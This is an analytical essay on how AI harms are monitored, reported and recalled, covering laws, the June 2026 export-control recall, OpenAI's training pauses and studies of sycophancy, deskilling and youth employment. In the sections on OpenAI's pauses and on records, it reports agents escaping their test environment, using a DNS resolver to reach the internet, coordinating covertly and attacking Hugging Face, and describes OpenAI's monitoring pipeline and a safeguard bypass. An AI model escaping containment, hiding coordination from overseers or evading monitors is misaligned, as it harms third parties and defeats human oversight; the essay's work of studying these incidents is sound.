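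OpenAI delayed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported in October that the order calls for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that it states that it does not create a licensing requirement. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

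Anthropic has publicly promised, as its side of the arrangement, to give government evaluators early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. The evaluators can then run their own tests alongside Anthropic's technical staff. Anthropic has also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

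Besides seeking early access, officials have asked companies to hold back models or limit who can use them. Before Fable's launch, the administration tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold back its latest models, an official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. OpenAI released them more widely in July.

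### Watching for faults in the system

Most monitoring of AI looks for faults in a system or for people misusing it. OpenAI set out how it watches models during training and testing in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
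3. The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the activity coming to light.
4. If the model has probably crossed an important security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step is a stopping rule under which doubt leads to a pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

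Other developers have stopping rules too. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares company safety policies and describes commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the company has suitable protections. The trigger is a model's performance in tests, not its effects on the people who use it.

Once a model is on sale, the developer also watches its customers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. It also invites outside researchers to report weaknesses they find, and is setting up a team to watch the most important reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that in November the company began letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards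 and monitoring from inside the company.

### What developers must report

Two laws require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets developers design their own safety practices but requires large developers to publish theirs, and it gives public bodies ways to check what companies claim. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as a way of producing evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

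Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers deaths or injuries that follow from stolen model weights or from losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts too, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but the law does not let the state stop a release.

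The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, in days, for these reports.

| Rules | Kind of incident | Deadline for first report |
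|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so they shorten only the last part of the detection lag and not the time before anyone notices the harm, which can be years.

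In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework explaining how it meets both sets of rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, employees, users or automated monitoring can flag an incident, and a response team then looks for the cause and contains the damage. Under the European rules, OpenAI also reviews the safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

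The AI Incident Database, a public database run by a non-profit, collects reports of harm that people submit, mostly from news stories. The OECD has a public monitor that searches the news for incidents automatically. Like the American vaccine database, both miss harms that nobody reports, and neither has a count of uses or a normal rate of harm to compare the reports with. A rise in recorded AI incidents could therefore mean more harm, more use or more journalists covering AI.

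### Watching for effects on society

Neither law's list of incidents includes gradual changes such as fewer openings for young translators or weaker writing among pupils. Nobody could say exactly when such a harm occurred, and no single developer would have caused it.

The companies publish some evidence on how people use their products. Since February 2025, Anthropic has released an Economic Index, which sorts conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work they resemble. In September 2025, OpenAI and outside economists published a study of ChatGPT, which found that more than 70% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work. Studies like these can reveal a new use quickly. But they cover what people ask an AI system, not what happens to those people afterwards, and each company sees only its own users.

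Statistical agencies come closer to watching society as a whole. The US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of firms and the European Central Bank's monthly survey of households can track the spread of AI from one round to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute, which mainly tests models, has also surveyed the public about using AI for emotional support. University researchers do much of the remaining monitoring, and they choose what to study and when to publish. None of these groups decides whether a model stays on the market, and no rule requires developers to respond to their findings.

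### The recall of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department placed both models under export controls. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., and it took effect immediately. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

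The first signal had come from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. (The official quoted by Axios said that Amazon had broken through the safeguards on Mythos, not Fable.) In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could do the same tasks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding.

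The models came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic restored it first on its own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow. 9to5Mac reported that, in return, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on procedures for future releases and report malicious activity.

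The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The interruption disrupted customers less than it might have because Anthropic's older models stayed available and customers had only had three days to start relying on Fable.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI twice stopped work on unreleased models in 2026. Both pauses affected training and testing, not products that the public was already using.

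The first followed the discovery on 20 July that some of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In late July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August. By then it had resumed some of the work under tighter controls, but its largest planned training run was still on hold.

The second pause began after an agent escaped again on 20 September. The agent was not supposed to have internet access, but it reached a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent questions through it to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI would continue only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break the system. According to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from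 the Chinese financial site 金融界, OpenAI's monitoring caught the escape, and training and evaluation resumed on 1 October, 11 days later.

OpenAI has since made its models faster to stop. Its frontier models now train without a live internet connection, and staff can halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model.

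### Rolling back to an earlier version

Organisations that use AI can also prepare to undo a change. The Australian government advises its agencies to plan how to introduce an AI system and how to return to the previous one. An agency can keep the old version running and move users to the new one gradually, while software checks that the new version is working. The system should switch back automatically if a failure defined in advance occurs, and a person should investigate any other failure and decide what to do.

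This works well for a crash or corrupted data. But a system can also do harm while running as designed, as Robodebt did, and a check on whether the software is working would not detect that.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it responds. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control or supervise. Customers send questions and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model, so the company can withdraw it by no longer running it for them.

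Other developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download. People with enough computing power can then run the model without contacting the developer, even offline, so the developer cannot shut it down. The developer can delete the files from its website, but this does not affect copies people already have, and it may not know who has them.

Suppose people have downloaded a model's weights 100,000 times and the developer asks them all to delete their copies. If they delete 99% of the copies, 1,000 remain, and anyone who has one can put the model back online. A vaccine maker can collect unsold doses, and any it misses eventually expire, but weights do not wear out and each copy is as good as the original. People who keep a copy can also retrain it to remove safeguards, then share the altered version under another name.

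Kimi K2.7 was one of the weaker models that matched Fable on the tasks in Amazon's report. It belongs to a Chinese series whose weights developers around the world have downloaded. An order like the one of 12 June could have stopped American cloud companies from offering such a model, but not people from running their own copies. Its developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to install it.

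## Which side effects of AI use have been caught, and how?

Even a company that can withdraw a model within hours must first learn that the model is doing harm. Reporting duties in California and Europe mostly cover sudden, serious incidents. Evidence of subtler harms has come from users' complaints, hospital records, classroom experiments and payroll data.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

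On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised poor ideas and encouraged anger, doubts and impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested the update before launch. The update did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of those tests measured flattery. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it decided to launch the update.

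A larger trial would probably not have changed that decision. Large samples help detect rare harms, but this fault could appear in any conversation. OpenAI measured approval, which flattery increases. It had made the same mistake in training by adding a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Hanoi's officials also rewarded a poor measure of what they wanted when they paid for rat tails.

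The first usable signal was the testers' unease before the launch. Widespread complaints from users followed, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could act quickly because it received the complaints, controlled the model and still had the old version.

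Even so, the release took two days and the problem took about three to become clear, so the update had already reached all users by then. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The discovery was also partly luck, because the flattery was so obvious. A model that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in use for months.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block a model that behaves badly even if users like it. It also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

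That kind of reliance made it harder to withdraw GPT-4o altogether than to undo a four-day-old update, because undoing the update gave users back what they were used to and withdrawing the model took it away. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over objections. Such protests show that some people are upset, but not how many or how badly the loss affects them.

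### Doctors on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. A combined analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma) by 8.1 percentage points. But a doctor who gets used to the marks may look less carefully without them.

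*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

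On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, about 3 points higher than on days without it but about 3 points lower than before the centres had any AI. Anyone comparing only the days with and without AI would credit AI with a gain, but the comparison group had itself changed, as it did in the French job-placement programme. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a change could explain part of the benefit in earlier trials. However, the 3-point shortfall from the rate before AI could be due to chance.

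The larger fall on days without AI has other possible explanations. Poland's national screening programme paused in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, so the centres performed almost twice as many diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that adjustments for age and sex did not capture. The study also had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall.

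A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Once adjusted for differences between patients, this final rate was not a clear improvement on the rate before AI.

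Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish fall may reflect a lapse of attention that ends once doctors stop relying on AI. The Norwegian study also does not rule out a loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such harm is.

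The Polish researchers found their result partly by luck. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said it was a surprise, according to Rogelberg (2025). Their trial was designed to test AI in cancer screening, but it also created days without AI, when they could check the doctors' unaided performance. A hospital that uses AI every day has no record of how its doctors perform without it, and may discover a loss of skill only when the system breaks down. Even in Poland, the study appeared more than three and a half years after the centres introduced AI.

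### Pupils after the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) planned for the possibility that AI would improve pupils' work without improving their learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* reports their randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, it covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version whose instructions were meant to protect learning, and the rest without AI.

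During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the protective version scored 127% higher. After the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used the protective version largely avoided this loss.

The harm came to light through a planned test without AI. Practice grades would have suggested a benefit instead. Asking the pupils would not have helped much either, because those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning, Knowledge at Wharton reports. Developers and schools could also act on the result, since a change to the chatbot's instructions removed most of the damage.

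Later evidence is more mixed. In November 2026 Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of research on AI in education. They found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of the 1,686 papers they had collected, up from 20 in their March review. Students were more likely to learn when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test. American college students who studied unfamiliar material with a general-purpose chatbot did better on later tests without it.

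How students use AI may explain why the American results differ from the Turkish one, but the studies do not prove it. Few follow students for long. Some found that gains lasted between three days and a week, but we can infer little from that about a child who uses a chatbot throughout secondary school.

Experiments like these become harder once nearly every student has a chatbot at home. In a paper in the Stanford review, Rismanchian and others instead compared two kinds of homework problems on an online mathematics platform. Some were text that students could paste into ChatGPT, and others used graphs that were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. The method resembles the comparison of Indian districts with more and less cash.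 FutureEd, which covers education research, cautions that this single study does not settle how much AI has reduced learning.

### Fewer openings for young workers

Nobody can identify the person who would have got a job that a firm decided not to fill, so this sort of harm is visible only in statistics. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for it in the records of ADP, a large American payroll company, using a sample of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how far AI could do or assist with their tasks, then divided them into five groups.

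Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service. It grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

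Firms mostly created this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were part of the cause.

Economists still dispute whether AI explains young workers' weaker employment growth in exposed occupations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed their estimate, but adjusting for education made a much bigger difference. In a sample of firms they could follow from 2018, young workers' employment growth was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting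 for the share of graduates in each occupation cut that gap to 9 points.

Something else may have hurt graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their education, in which case AI is less to blame. Or AI may replace the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education hides part of its effect. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and begun to shrink relative to others before ChatGPT existed. But they were back at about their earlier position by November 2022, so a return to normal does not explain why they kept falling for another three and a half years.

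### Why the figures disagree

The American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, shows a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, a difference that could be due to chance. In the ADP records for a comparable period, the difference was 13.2 points.

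Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between the payroll data and the survey to particular industries. In professional, information and financial services, the two nearly match, with gaps of 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, the payroll data show a gap of 7.4 points, but the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster, by 24.5 points. Part of the disagreement may come from the Census Bureau's 2024 revision of its immigration estimates, which changed how much weight each survey respondent received. Without the weights, the overall gap in the survey roughly doubles, to 4.7 points.

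The sources also cover different employers. The payroll sample contains mostly larger firms, and only those that stayed in it throughout the period. If a graduate a bank would once have hired now works for a new company with five employees, the payroll sample shows a lost job, while the household survey still counts the graduate as employed. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence about established American firms but not a reliable estimate for the whole economy. The household survey's weakness is that it includes relatively few people of any particular age and occupation.

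Researchers elsewhere have found weaker or less certain effects. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total employment in those occupations has not clearly fallen. The French Treasury also sees signs of a slowdown in young people's employment. It says nobody can yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, and that some employers blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

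Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a general slowdown.

Some of the difference arises because one study counts hires and the other counts jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 young workers, and 20 leave and 20 join every year. If it cuts hiring by a quarter, to 15, it still has 95 young workers after a year. The 25% fall in hiring has reduced employment by only 5%, which a small survey could easily miss. Hiring figures therefore give an earlier warning than employment figures, though they also fall sooner in an ordinary recession.

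### Who was looking, and for how long?

How quickly these effects came to light depended mostly on whether someone could see them in a single case:

| Side effect | AI in use from | First public evidence | Time to evidence | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | April 2025 | Users' complaints, April 2025 | About 3 days | Luck, after OpenAI's tests missed it |
| Fewer adenomas found without AI | Late 2021 | Study, August 2025 | Over 3½ years | Luck, through a trial of something else; still disputed |
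| Less learning in mathematics | November 2022 | Study, July 2024 | About 20 months | Design, through a randomised experiment |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | November 2022 | Study, August 2025 | 2¾ years | Design, using existing payroll records; cause disputed |

The detection lags for learning and jobs start at the release of ChatGPT. Among the groups that caught a side effect, only OpenAI could also end the harm. The Polish doctors could warn other hospitals and the economists could publish, but neither group controlled the systems it was studying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish updated employment figures every month, which should shorten the next detection lag.

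### Corrections that managers never see

Workers who fix AI's mistakes can delay the first sign of a problem. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) applies to AI a pattern that safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker described in other workplaces. A new tool raises expectations about how much people can do, but it also brings new complications, so workers invent ways to cope. A programmer might learn never to let an AI system change the code that controls logins, or to check that every software package it mentions exists. Managers see more work getting done and few failures. When a mistake does cause a failure, they blame the person who should have caught it.

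Suppose an AI tool makes 100 mistakes a month and staff correct 95 of them, so their manager sees only the other five. If the workload doubles, the tool makes 200 mistakes. If tired staff now catch only 90% of them, the manager sees 20, four times as many, although the tool's error rate hasn't changed. Had the staff recorded their corrections, the manager could have seen from the start how much depended on them.

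Allspaw constructed his examples to show how the pattern could unfold, so they are not evidence of how common it is. They do suggest caution about surveys in which executives say AI has changed little, because executives may not know what their staff are correcting. The pattern may also be linked to the fall in hiring, because the best checks depend on experience. Allspaw worries about engineers who have had AI from their first day and never learned the system well enough to doubt the AI's answers. If firms also hire fewer beginners, they may eventually run short of people who can spot the mistakes, though this would take years to appear.

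### Two school bans

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These bans are also large interventions and could have side effects. Although pupils who used chatbots to avoid homework may learn more, those who used them to get a second explanation may learn less.

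It is unclear whether anyone is measuring either effect. Walker and colleagues' review only includes studies up to June 2026, before the bans. New York's ban excludes high schools, so researchers could compare changes in the covered grades with changes in the same grades in other large cities, and use the high schools as a further check. Los Angeles's ban covers every grade, so researchers would have to rely on other districts for comparison. In both cities, they would need to know how much pupils used AI before the ban, and for what. This is hard to find out later, because few pupils will remember accurately and some will not want to admit using AI.

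Researchers would also need to measure how much AI use fell. A school can block chatbots on its own computers, but it has little control over a phone at home. If pupils kept using chatbots for homework, unchanged test scores would not show that AI is harmless, just as Tennessee's Project Challenge did not really test small classes.

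## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

Lessons from older interventions may apply to AI partly because people respond to rules in similar ways in very different fields. Paz (2025) argues this in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, after studying why engineering students drop out. Students choose courses to satisfy the university's rules, much as AI companies split their systems into modules to stay below a regulatory threshold. In both fields, small setbacks can cascade and early choices become hard to reverse. Paz calls the match formal, but supports it with a list of parallels. He accepts that AI policy lacks comparable data, because the rules are new and events move too fast. Similar problems are a good reason to try the same remedies, but don't show that they will work. Some of these remedies are easier to apply to AI deployment, and others are much harder.

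### Deciding what to measure

American health officials caught RotaShield's side effect quickly partly because they had named it in advance. It is harder to name a chatbot's possible harms in advance, because people use the same system to draft contracts, revise for exams and talk about grief. A developer that tracked five possible harms in each of 1,000 uses would make 5,000 comparisons and, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about 250 false alarms even if the system were harmless.

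Institutions that use AI can name harms in advance more easily. A school can decide beforehand to track scores on tests students take without AI, and a hospital can track how many growths its doctors find on days without it. This approach therefore works better for particular uses of AI than for a model as a whole.

It still misses unexpected effects, so broad surveys like the one that revealed Quebec's problems remain necessary. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes a similar criticism of the European Union's AI Act, which defines systemic risk in terms of effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable".

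### Who reads the records?

AI use leaves much better records than most policies do. A vaccine database depends on doctors to send in reports, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can record when each person used it, which version they used and what output they received. The company also knows the total number of uses, so it can calculate a rate of harm instead of just counting complaints.

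These records help only if someone reads them. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had opened unauthorised channels in May 2026. About 1,200 agents coordinated through an improvised message board. OpenAI did not detect the activity until July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach, even though the agents were taking part in its own test.

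Independent monitors need access to such records, but one company's records are not enough to show effects on society. A pupil may use one chatbot at school and another at home, and neither chatbot company's data will show that a firm has stopped hiring beginners. People also disagree about who counts as independent. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has questioned whether the evaluation group METR is independent.

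### Finding a comparison group

About 17.8% of the world's working-age population uses AI, according to an estimate cited by Torreggiani and colleagues. Non-users are the majority, but they make a poor comparison group. In Europe, at least, they are much older on average than users. AI also affects many of them indirectly, through their employers, teachers and rivals for jobs.

A company can't easily create a group without AI by withholding its own product. Suppose 40% of pupils in every region use a chatbot, and one company serves a quarter of those users, or 10% of all pupils. The company withholds its chatbot from half the regions, but four-fifths of its users there switch to a rival, so 38% of pupils still use a chatbot. Even if using one lowered a pupil's test score by 5 points, average scores in the two sets of regions would differ by only 0.1 points, which few studies could detect.

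The product also changes while researchers study it. If a company replaces its model every three months, a study lasting a nine-month school year covers at least three versions, and pupils will be using newer ones by the time the study is published. By then, a fault in one version may be gone, but the effects of relying on any chatbot may remain.

Companies have an advantage here because they can randomly give different versions to different users on the same day, as OpenAI did before it released the update that made its model flatter users. These tests work well for measuring effects on individual users, but they cannot measure effects that emerge between users, such as a polished cover letter losing its advantage when many applicants have one.

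### Spacing the stages

Mexico's government alone decided which villages joined its poverty programme and when, whereas AI has several competing companies, each of which may lose customers by waiting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both go slowly and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each developer gains more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3.

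The pressure is not quite that strong in practice. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But catching a harm that takes a year to appear would require much longer gaps between stages.

Staging is even harder when AI is available across borders. A government can introduce AI gradually in its own schools or welfare offices, where it decides what staff use, but it has far less control over the public, who can use foreign services or run downloaded models.

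### Fallbacks and end dates

A company can change software centrally within hours, much faster than a ministry can retrain thousands of staff, but a bad update can spread just as fast. Kolt and colleagues also warn that failures in different products may be connected, because many products depend on the same few models.

Suppose ten hospitals use ten unrelated AI systems, each of which fails on 1% of days. The chance of all ten failing on the same day is practically zero. If the systems all run on one model with that same failure rate, all ten fail together on three or four days a year. An older version of the model is a poor fallback if it has the same fault. The hospitals would need a backup from a different supplier, or staff who can still work without AI.

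End dates work better in laws about uses of AI than in laws about individual models, which companies may replace before the law expires. For example, a parliament could allow a welfare agency to assess claims with AI for three years and require an evaluation before voting on renewal. The final report required by the American daylight saving law was due after the law expired, too late to inform a decision on renewal.

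Rules about AI can also go out of date. Kolt and colleagues compared four American, Chinese and European frameworks from 2023 and 2024, and found that they included ways to make revisions but did not state what information should prompt one. They see advantages in this flexibility, since a rule that tries to anticipate every case will miss some. The drawback is that officials with full discretion can ignore a warning. Setting a target does not always prevent this. Britain's welfare department sped up the rollout of Universal Credit despite missing its own cost target.

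### Deploy early and correct

Supporters of early deployment argue that many harms appear only in use, so holding a system back delays both its benefits and the discovery of its faults. Gans takes a cautious version of this position, preferring small experiments to a pause.

Daniel Castro opposes slowing AI development in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He wants governments and companies to test, monitor and contain AI as it advances. More capable AI could help researchers find software flaws and test safeguards, so he thinks limiting its capabilities might also weaken the tools for managing it.

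Castro also argues that AI could cause human extinction only through a long chain of events. An AI system would have to become far more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain resources, avoid detection or containment, and overcome any remaining barriers. He writes that researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain in controlled settings, but that there is little evidence the whole sequence will happen. That is a fair assessment of the whole sequence, but OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for about two months and broke into another company's systems, so detection and containment have already failed at least once outside a controlled setting.

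Correcting harms also requires someone with a reason to do it. Sacks prefers to rely on market pressure and product liability, under which a company pays for harm its product causes. Constantin reports that European law will treat stand-alone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so a maker may have to pay even if it was not careless. Liability can work when an injured person can identify the product responsible, but a graduate whom no firm hired can't show which AI system, if any, was to blame.

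### Build resilience

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. They think policy should aim to reduce uncertainty and rely mainly on resilience to protect against catastrophes, and they argue that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

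A guide for policymakers, supported by the Montreal AI institute Mila, also recommends resilience. Régis and colleagues write in their OECD article that governments can reduce weak points, limit the spread of harm and stay able to adapt, even when they cannot estimate how likely a harm is. Their example is cyberattacks. AI can help with some of the tasks in an attack, and nobody knows how much more frequent or severe attacks will become, but a hospital that keeps offline backups and can work on paper for a week is better off in any case.

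Resilience takes time to build, and the people who have to build it often did not choose the change. If Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is right, they will have that time. The share of euro-area workers using AI doubled in two years, which is some evidence against the forecast. But the short weekly hours of use in Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives suggest that many people can adopt AI without using it heavily.

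If change comes faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, building resilience may require slowing AI down. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kolt and colleagues argue for early action using complexity theory, the study of systems whose many parts affect one another. A small fault in such a system can cascade, as when a power cut brings down the internet, which then causes further power cuts. Feedback can also magnify errors. AI models learn partly from text that other models wrote, so a bias may grow from one generation to the next. By the time regulators have complete evidence, acting may cost more and achieve less, just as closing borders does little once a disease has spread widely.

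Their argument depends on how damage and expenses grow. When a harm spreads through connected systems, the damage from waiting often multiplies, while the cost of early safeguards often grows by a steady amount. Suppose a fault would do damage of 1 at first, and the total would double every week. A safeguard costs 2 a week, and early tests suggest a 5% chance that the fault is real. If conclusive evidence takes eight weeks, the expected damage from waiting is 12.8 (5% of 256), less than the 16 the safeguard would cost. If it takes ten weeks, the expected damage is 51.2, and the safeguard would cost only 20. But if the damage grew by just 1 a week, the expected damage after ten weeks would be 0.55, far less than the cost of the safeguard.

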